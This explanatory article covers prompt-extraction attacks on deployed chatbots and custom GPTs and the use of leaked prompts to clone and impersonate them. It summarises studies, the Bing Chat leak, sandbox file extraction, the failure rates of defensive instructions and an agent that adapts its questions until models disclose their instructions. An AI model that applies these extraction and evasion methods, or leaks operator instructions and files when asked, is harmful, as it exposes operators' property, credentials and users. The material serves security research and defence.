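# Extracting the hidden instructions, code and data of deployed chatbots, and using copied bots to impersonate the originals

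## What a deployed chatbot consists of and what can be taken from it

A chatbot on a company's website usually consists of a large language model that somebody else trained, plus a layer of text, files and code that the company running the chatbot (the operator) has added. The operator's layer turns the model's general ability to read and write into a bank's assistant or a maths tutor. Operators mostly keep that layer hidden, but since early 2023 users have repeatedly got chatbots to disclose pieces of it. Anyone who has those pieces can build a second chatbot that behaves much like the first and offer it to the public as the original.

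For many products, the layer is most of what the operator owns. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) argues that the "secret sauce" of such a product is often only how the operator uses the model, because anyone can probably rent or download the model itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the operator's instructions to the program logic of ordinary software, and the model to a general-purpose engine that runs it.

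### The parts

Those instructions are in the system prompt, hidden text that the operator places before the user's messages to tell the model what role to play and which rules to follow. Early products had little else. Later ones add tools, which are outside functions the model can call, such as a search or a database query. The model needs only a description of each function, not its code. According to *Define tools*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for programmers using its Claude models, a description consists of a name, a plain-text explanation and a specification of the inputs. Anthropic recommends at least three or four sentences per tool, covering what it does, when to use it and what it leaves out. Together, good tool descriptions therefore form a fairly complete manual of the operator's internal functions.

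Many chatbots also have a knowledge base, a collection of the operator's documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the chatbot fetches relevant passages from these documents and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Some platforms let the builder attach individual files as well. A deployed chatbot also includes credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to the operator's databases and paid services, and the code that connects all these parts. In some products, that code includes a sandbox, an isolated environment where the chatbot runs programs.

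Take an invented example, a pharmacy chain with a support bot on its website.

| Part | What the pharmacy has | Where it is when the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A commercial model, rented by the request | On the AI company's servers |
| System prompt | Two pages: the bot's name and tone, a rule that questions about children's doses go to a pharmacist, a limit above which refunds go to a human, a ban on disclosing any of this | In the text the model receives |
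| Tool descriptions | A stock lookup and an order lookup | In the text the model receives |
| Uploaded file | A table of brand-name medicines and their cheaper equivalents | In the text, whole or in part |
| Knowledge base | Product leaflets, the returns policy, some staff memos | A few passages at a time in the text |
| Credentials | The password to the stock database | On the pharmacy's server, if the programmers were careful |
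| Surrounding code | The program that runs the chat | On the pharmacy's server |

### One request, step by step

A customer asks whether the Station Road branch has a certain hay fever spray and whether she can return it after opening it.

1. The chat window sends her message to the pharmacy's server.
2. Code on the server searches the knowledge base for passages about returns. It finds two, one from the public returns policy and one from a staff memo that lets branch managers make exceptions for regular customers.
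3. The code sends the AI company a bundle: system prompt, tool descriptions, the two passages, the conversation so far and the new message.
4. The AI company's software joins the bundle into one sequence of text. Anthropic's documentation shows how the front of that sequence looks for Claude: a sentence announcing that tools are available, formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the operator's own system prompt, and the tool configuration. The conversation comes after it.
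5. The model continues the sequence one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Here the continuation is a request to run the stock lookup for this spray and this branch.
6. The pharmacy's code runs the lookup, using the database password, which the model never receives. It adds the result to the text and sends everything back for another round.
7. The model now writes an answer. The code may run it through a filter before it appears in the chat window.

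The model received perhaps several thousand words, including the staff memo and the refund limit, to produce the two sentences the customer sees. The code sends the system prompt again with every message she types, so each message is another chance to extract it.

### Why the model can repeat what the user was not meant to see

Much of the bot's job is repeating text from earlier in the sequence. The pharmacy wants it to quote the returns policy in its answers, but the bot can repeat the memo beside the policy in the same way. The pharmacy has no reliable way to mark the policy as quotable and the memo as private.

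In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the difficulty by comparing language models with databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and careless websites would execute them. Programmers solved this with queries that keep commands and user input separate, so that the database can never run the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. Inside it, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". The pharmacy's instructions and the customer's message both affect the prediction of what comes next, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow the pharmacy's when the two conflict.

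Prompt injection exploits this with input written so that the model follows it instead of the operator's instructions. The input can come from someone other than the person chatting. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to make a recruiter's screening system approve the candidate. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system that someone without its privileges can persuade to use them on their behalf.

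Several models use markers to separate the system prompt from the user's message, and developers train them to give the system prompt more weight. Zhang and colleagues tested models with such markers and still recovered at least nine tenths of the text of 86% of the prompts they had given to GPT-4. That was a 2023 model, but in 2026 Yang and colleagues extracted system prompts from more than 80% of the 1,200 commercial applications they tried. Many of those prompts contained a defensive instruction, a sentence that forbids the model to reveal the prompt, but the model receives this instruction as more text in the same sequence.

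Prompt extraction means getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt in its answers, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a special case of prompt injection. In their formal version, the service responds to a user's message *q* with *f*(*q*) = LM(*p*, *q*), the model's output given *q* and the secret prompt *p*. The attacker sends messages *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ and assembles the answers *f*(*a*₁), …, *f*(*a*ₖ) into a guess *g*. Zhang and colleagues count an exact match when every sentence of *p* appears word for word in *g*, and an approximate match when the longest sequence of tokens that *p* and *g* share, in order but possibly with gaps, covers at least 90% of *p*.

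They allow the attacker only about 100 messages and black-box access, which means the attacker can send messages and read answers but can't see the model or its setup. Any customer of the pharmacy has the same access. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 this way cost them less than a dollar.

Hidden text can also leak without anyone tricking the model. Open WebUI is a program organisations use to run their own chat services. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that one version sent the administrator's system prompts to the browser of every ordinary user who logged in. The fault was in the code around the model, and programmers can fix such faults in the usual way.

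### Bing Chat and Bard, 2023

Microsoft presented Bing Chat, a search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, on Tuesday, February 7, 2023. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), Stanford student Kevin Liu had extracted its system prompt by Wednesday. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted excerpts the next day. The excerpts included the bot's internal name, Sydney, and a rule to refuse any request for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

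A language model can invent a plausible system prompt as easily as it can copy one, and The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned at the time that all of the text might be hallucinated or out of date. Liu replied that the bot kept reciting similar text, which is decent evidence because inventions tend to vary from one attempt to the next. Zhang and colleagues later applied the same idea by training a small model on 16,000 extraction attempts to estimate how much of the true prompt an answer contained, based on how well the answers agreed with one another. When the estimate was high, the answer was correct more than 90% of the time on every language model they report except the small Alpaca-7B, where it was correct 80% of the time.

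They then attacked live products. Bing Chat did not reveal its prompt in English, probably because a filter blocked word-for-word copies, but it did in other languages. One version, translated back into English, described two tools, a web search and an image generator, and included an instruction to refuse to discuss the rules. Google's chatbot Bard produced text in German, Spanish, French and Dutch. This result is weaker than the Bing Chat one because the text is short and generic, like something a model might write about itself unprompted, and the four versions agree more in substance than in wording.

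Zhang and colleagues could check their Claude 3 extraction because Anthropic had published a version of the system prompt. The extraction from March 2024 matched it closely, but lacked three sentences and had one extra. The same differences appeared in several languages, so they think Anthropic may have edited the prompt in between.

### From recovered text to a working copy

The threat begins with extraction and continues with redeployment, in which somebody puts the recovered material behind a new chat window and opens it to the public. A copier may be able to skip extraction, because public collections of leaked system prompts already exist. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, links to some of them in its reference list.

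The copier needs the recovered text and a rented model for the second stage. The system prompt set the manner and rules of the pharmacy's bot, and the same text will have much the same effect on the same model in another person's account. Zhang and colleagues write that a person with the prompt can "essentially replicate" the product's behaviour. Yang and colleagues found the core task logic in every prompt that leaked, and considered it enough to reconstruct or clone the application.

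The copier may not know which model the original runs on, but he can often work it out. Zhang and colleagues set up 60 test services on six models and extracted their prompts. They then ran each recovered prompt on all six models and picked the one whose answers most resembled the service's. They identified the right model 71.7% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. A wrong guess may matter little if another good model follows the same instructions.

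He does not get the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, which stay with the AI company, but he doesn't need them as long as he can pay for access to the model. The pharmacy keeps its stock database, its customers' orders, and its accounts with suppliers and payment services. He knows from the tool descriptions that a stock lookup exists and what inputs it takes, but his copy can give stock figures only if he builds a substitute or lets the model make them up. So "essentially replicate" is most accurate for products that consist mostly of a prompt, and less accurate the more a product depends on live data or on a model that the operator has trained further. A clone used for impersonation may not need working tools, though, because a customer who believes she is talking to her pharmacy will type in her order number and her medical questions before she discovers that the stock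 figures are made up.

Operators lose more when they carelessly put credentials in the system prompt. Yang and colleagues found a popular travel-planning app whose developer had included the key to a paid map service there, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service on the developer's account.

None of this is distillation, which trains a new model on another model's outputs and so copies abilities where prompt extraction copies instructions.

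### How OWASP describes the risk

OWASP keeps a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition dropped model theft and added system prompt leakage, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes. The new entry, OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, treats the leak itself as a minor concern and advises developers not to regard the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. OWASP sees the danger in what developers store in the prompt or delegate to it, for example a password, or a bank's daily transaction limit that exists only as an instruction to the model. It advises developers to keep credentials where the model has no direct access to them and to enforce limits and permissions in ordinary code. It adds that users can infer many of the rules anyway by using the bot and watching what it refuses.

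This advice seems right for preventing break-ins, but it does much less to prevent copying. Suppose the pharmacy follows all of it, keeping the password on the server and the refund limit in the payment software. A copier who extracts the system prompt can't get into the database or issue himself a refund, but he still has the text he needs to clone the bot. Zhang and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, consider that text intellectual property and its loss a harm in itself. The size of the harm depends on the prompt. A rival could recreate two paragraphs of house style in an afternoon, but a long prompt for a specialised product may have taken months of testing.

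Operators disagree about how much there is to protect. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reports that Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its chat products but not the accompanying tool prompts, which leaked anyway.

OWASP (2026) released its next edition that August and renamed the entry "hidden context exposure". According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the entry now also covers developer instructions, tool descriptions and policy text, and OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders could discover all of it. The entry ranks eighth on the new list, and prompt injection is still first. Prompt injection holds that rank because of practitioners' judgment, and would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite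 Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks end up in public databases.

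## Instructions and files taken from apps in public chatbot stores

In November 2023 OpenAI began letting paying ChatGPT users build their own chatbots, called custom GPTs, without programming. Users give ChatGPT instructions and, optionally, files and tools. OpenAI opened a public catalogue of these chatbots, the GPT Store, in January 2024. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of three million custom GPTs by that month. Quora, ByteDance and Alibaba, among others, run similar stores.

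Chatbot stores let researchers test many apps by different builders, since anyone with an account can message them. A team can send the same requests to every app and count how many disclose their system prompts. Four teams did this between 2023 and 2026, and each got the prompts of most of the apps it tried. Their headline rates can't be read as a trend over time, because the teams differed considerably in how hard they tried and in what they counted as a leak.

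### 216 custom GPTs in 2023

*Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2023) reports a test that researchers at Northwestern University ran within weeks of the launch of custom GPTs. They tested 16 GPTs made by OpenAI and 200 made by other builders, which they sampled from an online directory.

The researchers first queried an OpenAI interface for data about each custom GPT. It returned more than the website displayed, including the names and sizes of uploaded files and the builder's specifications for outside services. They then picked one of a few ready-made requests, depending on whether the GPT had files and could run code. ChatGPT's answers vary at random, and some broke off before the useful part, so they allowed up to three attempts and counted a success if any of them produced the information they wanted.

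| Custom GPTs | Number | System prompt extracted | Files extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to run code | 96 | 90 | 10 of 10 |
| Able to run code | 120 | 120 | 14 of 14 |
| All | 216 | 210 (97.2%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |

The 100% success rate for extracting files comes from only 24 custom GPTs. A true rate of 88% would still produce 24 successes out of 24 about one time in twenty. Yu and colleagues also had no original prompts to compare with, so they had to judge success from the answers. Still, they described their requests as simple, and these worked on nearly every target.

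All six failures involved GPTs that could not run code. Yu and colleagues suspect that defensive instructions prevented extraction, but some of the prompts they did extract also contained such instructions. They then ran a small experiment on four custom GPTs of their own, each with a popular defensive instruction. Four of the researchers, all experienced at such attacks, had ten messages per target. All four extracted the system prompt within two to nine messages when the GPT could run code, but only one succeeded when it could not, on the ninth message. All four obtained the files whether or not the GPT could run code.

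Code made extraction easier by giving attackers more ways to ask for hidden text. A request to compute something about the text doesn't look much like a request to reveal it, and an instruction against revealing the text may not cover the computation.

### Uploaded files

Users had noticed the problem with files in the first week. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023), the salary-comparison site Levels.fyi had uploaded a spreadsheet of technology salaries so that its custom GPT could draw charts from it, and users could download the whole spreadsheet by asking. OpenAI then warned builders on the upload page that conversations might include file contents and that files could be downloaded when Code Interpreter, ChatGPT's tool for running code, was on. The Decoder could not find out whether OpenAI considered the downloads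 a bug.

By the time Shen and colleagues ran their tests, OpenAI had restricted downloads of a GPT's uploaded files. The platform places these files in the sandbox where Code Interpreter runs, so that the code can read them. The builder could download a file from the sandbox, but an ordinary user who followed the same link got an error message. However, the chatbot's code ran at the user's request and could read every file in the sandbox. Shen and colleagues used this access to get around the download restriction.

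The file extraction test covered 450 randomly chosen custom GPTs with files. Of the 296 with Code Interpreter on, 284 (95.95%) leaked original files, 1,177 in all. Six of the other twelve had a fault that stopped them from producing download links for anyone, and six had defensive instructions that blocked the attempt. None of the 154 GPTs with Code Interpreter off leaked original files.

Shen and colleagues counted only extractions of the original file, so their zero is consistent with the ten out of ten that Yu and colleagues reported for GPTs unable to run code. Yu and colleagues accepted a file's text printed in the chat. A builder who turned Code Interpreter off prevented users from taking the original file, but they could still copy its contents.

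File contents also leaked outside the model's replies. When a custom GPT searched its files, OpenAI's server sent the full text of the retrieved files to the user's browser, though the screen showed only the answer. Anyone who recorded the browser's traffic could read them. In the 1,466 custom GPTs whose traffic Shen and colleagues recorded, this flaw exposed 55.3% of the files. The smallest files in each GPT leaked, up to a total of about 100,000 tokens, apparently because the platform prepared files for searching in order of size. The server also sent file titles and sizes at the start of every conversation. Like the Open WebUI flaw, these are faults in ordinary code that programmers can fix.

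Asking a chatbot about its files was the least reliable method. Shen and colleagues knew the real file titles from the browser traffic, so they could check the answers. Accuracy was 84% for GPTs with Code Interpreter and 65% for those without. Some GPTs listed only some of their files, and others made files up. Earlier researchers had often treated a file name in an answer as proof of a leak, but some of those names were probably made up too.

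Two of the researchers read 566 of the PDFs and classed 163 of them (28.8%) as infringing because each carried an explicit notice against copying. These included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, internal forms of a listed company worth about $400 million, and training material for certification exams priced at more than $2,000. The builder of a custom GPT usually owns the instructions they wrote, but many of the files belonged to someone else. A publisher's textbook can be copied first by the builder and then by anyone who asks the chatbot for it.

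### 10,000 custom GPTs in 2024

Wei and Xue (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, tested system prompts on a much larger scale. To include both popular and obscure custom GPTs, they sorted a list of 100,000 into three groups by number of conversations, then drew 10,000 at random. They ran the tests from July to October 2024.

The researchers worked in three phases, moving a GPT to the next phase only if they had not yet extracted its instructions. In phase one, a program asked openly for the exact text of the instructions. In phase two, it disguised the request as a harmless text-processing task, and where that failed, the researchers adapted the wording by hand. In phase three, instead of seeking the original text, they talked with the chatbot over several turns about what it did and how, and had it help draft instructions for a similar one.

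| Phase | GPTs tried | Prompts obtained | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: open request | 10,000 | 9,515 | 95.2% |
| Two: disguised request, automated | 485 | 161 | 96.8% |
| Two: disguised request, adapted by hand | 324 | 217 | 98.9% |
| Three: reconstruction through conversation | 107 | 54 | 99.5% |

Only 53 of the 10,000 apps resisted every phase of the attack. Wei and Xue give the total after phase two as 98.8%, slightly below what their own counts add up to. Most of the successful extractions came from the phase that took the least effort.

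To decide whether an answer was a real prompt, the program looked for the standard sentence that OpenAI puts at the start of every custom GPT's instructions. This check is weak by itself because the sentence is public and some of the requests quoted part of it, so a model could easily put it at the top of a made-up prompt. Wei and Xue therefore took 500 of the GPTs that had leaked in phase one and extracted each prompt three times with different requests. For 80.5% of them, the versions were more than 90% similar on three measures. Most of the rest differed because some answers included OpenAI's standard instructions along with the builder's.

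For 50 of the prompts that had needed work by hand, they did something closer to what a copier would do and built a clone, a chatbot that reproduces another's instructions without permission. Each clone used the recovered prompt and the original GPT's public name and description. They then put the same questions to the original and the clone and measured semantic similarity, a score for how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Original and clone averaged 0.814, while two answers from the same original to the same question averaged 0.825. The clones' answers were therefore almost as close to the originals' answers as the originals' repeated answers were to each other. The questions were the samples that each GPT offered on its welcome page, so a user with unusual questions might have noticed more of a difference.

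The 54 phase-three reconstructions are better described as working imitations than as stolen prompts, because the standard for success was looser. Wei and Xue counted a reconstruction as successful if the resulting clone's answers fell within the normal spread of the original's, and that spread was wide. If the cutoff was one standard deviation below the average, a similarity of about 0.66 was enough.

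A separate team at Macquarie University in Sydney (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) got a similar result with less effort. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, they sent a fixed set of requests to 14,904 custom GPTs, drawn at random from a catalogue of 349,000, and report that 92.2% leaked their system prompts. They did not escalate against the ones that refused, so their figure is best compared with the 95.2% from phase one. The two teams used different samples and different requests, yet their results were within three percentage points of each other. This is good reason to believe that a plain request worked on more than nine in ten custom GPTs at the time.

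### 1,200 apps on six platforms in 2026

These figures all come from one company's store. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues published results for six stores: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi. They picked 200 apps from each, with a range of popularity levels, functions and categories. Most apps on the GPT Store and Poe consist mainly of a system prompt, while the four Chinese companies' platforms also support more complex apps with tools and multi-step workflows.

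They collected requests that security enthusiasts had already published, sent each one to every app ten times, and stored the answers. Their rule for confirming a leak makes the study more careful than the earlier ones. If a developer had left contact details, they sent him the text they had found and asked whether it was his system prompt. If they could not get confirmation that way, at least seven of the ten answers to the same request had to contain the suspected prompt with consistent meaning. Two researchers then reviewed the records separately, and the leak counted only if both agreed.

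By this rule 1,064 of the 1,200 apps leaked, or 88.7%. Yang and colleagues hide the platforms' names behind letters.

| Platform | Leaked, of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 178 | 89.0% |
| B | 181 | 90.5% |
| C | 186 | 93.0% |
| D | 162 | 81.0% |
| E | 170 | 85.0% |
| F | 187 | 93.5% |

A developer's confirmation is about the best evidence available from outside a product. But Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers directly, so if each had one app in the sample, the evidence for at least 696 of the leaks must be consistency between answers. Consistency is reasonable evidence, as it was for Bing Chat, but the rule requires answers to match in meaning, not necessarily in wording. A chatbot that gave the same loose summary of its job seven times could pass, especially if the summary followed its public description. The two reviewers were meant to catch such cases, and how many they caught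 depends on their judgment.

The rule can also miss vulnerable apps. An app that disclosed its whole prompt in five answers out of ten would count as secure, although a thief needs only one such answer. So the share of apps that a determined person could copy may be higher or lower than 88.7%.

The fall from 98.9% in 2024 to 88.7% in 2026 is not evidence of progress, because the two studies used different methods. Wei and Xue adapted their requests by hand to the GPTs that resisted, while Yang and colleagues used a fixed collection of requests. The GPT Store's own rates can't be compared precisely either, because the letter that stands for it in the 2026 results is unknown. Its 2026 rate is somewhere between 81.0% and 93.5%.

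### What the leaked prompts contained

Yang and colleagues sorted the contents of the leaked prompts by type, and a prompt could belong to more than one type. The app counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| Content | Share of leaking apps | Apps, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Functional logic: the task and the rules for doing it | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details: tool calls, workflow names, inputs and outputs | 5.1% | 54 |
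| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal data: names, emails, phone numbers, home addresses | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets: keys, private service addresses, system identifiers | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal rules for defending the underlying model | 0.8% | 9 |

The top row, which applies to every leak, matters most to someone who wants to clone an app. The workflow details help with cloning more complex apps because they describe which tools the original calls and with what inputs. The less common items further down matter more to other people. For example, a home address in a system prompt doesn't help anyone build a clone, but it endangers the developer who put it there, presumably believing nobody else would read it.

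The internal rules in the last row came mainly from apps on Platform A. They are instructions for recognising and refusing attacks on the underlying model. Someone who has read them knows which requests the model will refuse and can word an attack to avoid refusal.

One of the access secrets was the map-service key in the travel-planning app, which worked out routes by calling Amap, a Chinese map service. Such services identify a customer by a key, a long string of characters sent with each request. The developer had written the key into the system prompt. Someone who extracted it could use it in their own program to send Amap as many requests as the account allowed. These would look to Amap like the travel app's requests and would use up the developer's quota.

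After Yang and colleagues wrote to the developer, he cancelled the key, which ended the danger to his Amap account. He could keep a new key from leaking the same way by having a server add it after the model has written its request, as the pharmacy's server does with its database password. There is no such remedy for the rest of the prompt, because the instructions for planning a trip still work for anyone who has copied them.

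### Defensive instructions among the apps that leaked

About 52% of the leaking apps had a defensive instruction in their prompts. This figure doesn't show whether such instructions prevent leaks, or how likely an app with one is to leak, because it covers only the apps that leaked. Nobody outside has seen the prompts of the 136 apps that didn't leak, so nobody knows how many of those had a defensive instruction.

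Of the 1,064 leaking apps, about 553 had a defensive instruction and 511 did not. The rest of the analysis depends on an assumption about the other 136 apps.

| Assumption about the 136 apps that did not leak | Leak rate with a defensive instruction | Leak rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| All had one | 553 of 689 (80%) | 511 of 511 (100%) |
| 52% had one, as among the leaking apps | 553 of 624 (89%) | 511 of 576 (89%) |
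| None had one | 553 of 553 (100%) | 511 of 647 (79%) |

The same 52% is compatible with a defensive instruction that stops a fifth of the leaks, one that does nothing, and one that makes matters worse, though the last seems unlikely. Even on the most favorable assumption, about four in five apps with a defensive instruction leaked anyway, so developers can't count on one to prevent leaks.

Wei and Xue come closer to an answer because they kept attacking the GPTs that had resisted and eventually saw most of those GPTs' prompts. Of the 2,157 custom GPTs they counted with a defensive instruction, 77.5% leaked to the open requests of phase one. By their count, every GPT without such an instruction leaked in that phase. So a defensive instruction does seem to stop some of the simplest attempts, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers disguised their requests.

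This comparison has two weaknesses. The percentages add up only if all 485 GPTs that survived phase one are counted as having a defensive instruction, but the researchers never recovered the text for 107 of them and appear to have assumed the instruction was there. Some GPTs also left out the defensive part when they recited their instructions, which would make the number of defended GPTs that leaked look smaller than it was. The same omission could affect the 52%.

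The wording of the defensive instructions made some difference. GPTs that disclosed their prompts in phase one tended to have only a simple prohibition against doing so. Those that lasted longer had longer defensive passages, with examples of forbidden requests and a fixed reply. Even so, some disclosed their prompts in response to a request that their instructions listed as forbidden.

How well an instruction works can also depend on the text around it. Shen and colleagues took three defensive instructions from real custom GPTs, tested each alone and with three ordinary system prompts, and tried to download the GPTs' files. One instruction blocked every download when used alone but none when combined with any of the three prompts. Another worked with one prompt and failed with the other two. The most effective, which explicitly banned downloading and copying files, blocked every download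 in three set-ups and three quarters of them in the fourth. With only four test files in each GPT, these results are rough, but they suggest that builders can't assume an instruction that worked in someone else's GPT will work in theirs. Yang and colleagues also ran a controlled test of seven defences, keeping the system prompt fixed and varying only the defence.

### How the platforms responded

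OpenAI responded to all of the teams that reported leaks to it. Yu and colleagues told the company about the interface that disclosed file names and service specifications, and by the time they published, direct queries no longer returned this information. InfoQ (2024) reports that OpenAI also patched flaws found by Adversa AI, a security company that had extracted prompts, the names of outside services and the contents of documents from custom GPTs. Shen and colleagues later found another leak, file titles in the browser traffic at the start of each conversation, and OpenAI acknowledged that report as well.

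OpenAI promised less about prompt injection in general, telling Wired that it was working to make its products more robust "while also maintaining the models' usefulness and task performance".

In 2026 all six platforms acknowledged the reports from Yang and colleagues. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid or credited the researchers through their bounty schemes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The other four recognised the risk without assigning it a severity. OpenAI states in the policy for its own scheme that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program", because they are not separate bugs that somebody can fix directly. This is a fair description of the problem, but it gives app builders no date by which to expect a fix. When Yang and colleagues published, they were still waiting to hear from the platforms about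 remedies.

Many of the individual developers who replied were surprised that users could see their system prompts. Some removed personal information or cancelled exposed keys, which is about all a developer can do without the platform's help.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, the product that most of this research studied. Its help page *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date, and February 11, 2027 for workspaces under the US government's FedRAMP security programme and others with an approved deferral. Personal accounts can no longer create new custom GPTs. The replacement is the plugin, a package of reusable instructions, reference files and connected apps. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, builders may be able to move a custom GPT's published instructions and knowledge into a plugin. The plugin would then have the same instructions, so anyone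 who extracted them from the custom GPT in 2024 would already have them.

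## An automated agent that recovers the prompts of commercial assistants

When a custom GPT refused their standard requests, Wei and Xue reworded the requests by hand. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes JustAsk, an AI agent that can do this job. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results without a person directing each step. JustAsk questions other models, tracks which kinds of question get them to disclose their instructions, and picks its next question accordingly.

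The idea came from an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude Code passes some jobs, such as searching files or planning, to subagents that have their own system prompts. The researchers asked Claude Code for its system prompt and got it. The subagents refused a similar request at first, but revealed their prompts after the researchers told Claude Code to approach them more strategically. The five recovered prompts totaled 6,973 tokens, roughly ten pages of text.

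### Computed queries in 2024

Earlier automated attacks found their queries by calculation. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, treated the attacker's message as the unknown in an optimisation problem. They had only black-box access to the apps they wanted to attack, so they built stand-ins from an open model on their own computers and a set of sample system prompts. For any candidate message *q*, they could then calculate how likely the stand-in was to repeat its own prompt *p* word for word. They looked for the *q* that minimised

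L(*q*) = −Σₚ (1/*n*ₚ) log Pr(*p* | *p*, *q*),

where *n*ₚ is the number of tokens in *p* and the sum runs over all the sample prompts. The program replaced tokens in *q* one at a time, using the gradient (a measure of how the loss responds to small changes) to shortlist replacements. Repeating a whole prompt is a hard target to hit at once, so the search first aimed at the opening 30 or 50 tokens and then extended the target in steps. It took about two hours on one graphics processor for a model with seven billion parameters.

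Hui and colleagues then sent four finished queries to each of 50 apps on Poe and took the longest text shared by two answers as the prompt. They recovered 68% of the prompts exactly, ignoring punctuation, compared with 20% for the handwritten queries of Zhang and colleagues. The results could be checked because all 50 apps had public system prompts.

Those prompts were short, averaging about 97 tokens, and accuracy fell as prompts got longer in the tests on stand-in models. PLeak's queries were also fixed once the calculation ended, so it could not respond to a refusal. JustAsk can respond to refusals and needs no stand-in model.

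### How JustAsk chooses its questions

Zheng and colleagues gave JustAsk 28 types of question, half for use in a single message and half for use over several. Some types use unusual formats or framings that a model's safety training may not have covered. Others exploit its training to be helpful. The agent words the questions itself but doesn't invent new types. The researchers call the system "self-evolving", which overstates what it does, since it learns only which of the 28 types to use.

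Each round has four steps.

1. The agent scores every type and picks the one with the highest score.
2. It writes a question of that type and sends it.
3. It compares the answer with earlier ones to decide whether the attempt succeeded.
4. It updates the record for that type.

The score balances known successes against types the agent has hardly tried:

score(*s*) = *r*ₛ + √2 · √(ln *N* / *n*ₛ)

Here *n*ₛ is the number of attempts with type *s*, *r*ₛ is the share of them that succeeded, and *N* is the number of attempts across all types. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the agent uses a type more.

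Suppose the agent has made ten attempts. Four of the eight with type A worked, and both with type B failed. A scores 0.50 + 0.76 = 1.26 and B scores 0 + 1.52 = 1.52, so the agent tries B again. If B fails again, its score drops to 1.26 and A's rises to 1.27, so the agent goes back to A.

It's unclear how much this learning contributed. In the published pseudocode, the records start empty for each new target and the search stops at the first success, so within one target the agent could learn only what fails. Recording what worked helps only if the records carry over to the next target. The agent was also limited to 20 attempts per model, fewer than the number of question types. The researchers report that it succeeded on the first attempt for 85% of the models they tested, so the search usually didn't need to continue.

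### 41 models

Zheng and colleagues ran JustAsk on 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to models from many companies. Some were near the frontier in January 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2-codex and Gemini 3 Pro. They report success on all 41. It took an average of 4.8 turns of conversation for the 12 closed models, 2.4 for the 23 open ones and 1.3 for the six community-modified versions. The most productive type of question invited the model to reflect on itself.

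The researchers had no true prompt to compare with for nearly all of these models, so they defined success as agreement between answers. A separate model turned each answer into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, and the semantic similarity of two answers was the cosine of the angle between their lists. The researchers averaged two similarity scores, one for repeats of the same question type and one for different types. They counted an average of 0.7 as success, and the result depends heavily on that threshold.

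| Agreement required | Models that pass, of 41 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 41 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 37 | 90.2% |
| 0.80 | 30 | 73.2% |
| 0.85 | 19 | 46.3% |

The recovered texts are less impressive than the headline rate suggests. Only Grok 4.1 Fast produced actual prompt text. Another 29% of the models gave detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% gave little more than a name and general principles about being helpful and avoiding harm.

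There may not have been much else to find, because the operator supplies the system prompt with each request, and in this test the researchers sent the requests themselves. Unless a provider had added hidden text, the model had no system prompt, and its answers about its "instructions" could only describe behavior it had learned in training.

Eleven of the 41 models also named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. A company's hidden instructions are unlikely to name a rival as the developer, so at least that part of the answers probably came from training data. StepFun's Step3 named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI as its developer depending on the type of question, but still passed the agreement test with a score of 0.770.

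### Five commercial assistants

A June 2026 revision of the study adds a test on finished products, which do have an operator's instructions. It covers three command-line programming assistants (Google's Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI), the code editor Cursor, which has a built-in assistant, and the search assistant Perplexity. In this test, the researchers compared the recovered text with a reference prompt.

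JustAsk's mean similarity to the reference was 0.703, compared with 0.606, 0.503 and 0.420 for three earlier methods. The earlier methods included Raccoon, a 2024 collection of extraction attacks, and a model that Collin Zhang, John Morris and Vitaly Shmatikov had trained to infer a prompt from a chatbot's answers. Raccoon did better than JustAsk on Gemini CLI, scoring 0.919 to JustAsk's 0.872.

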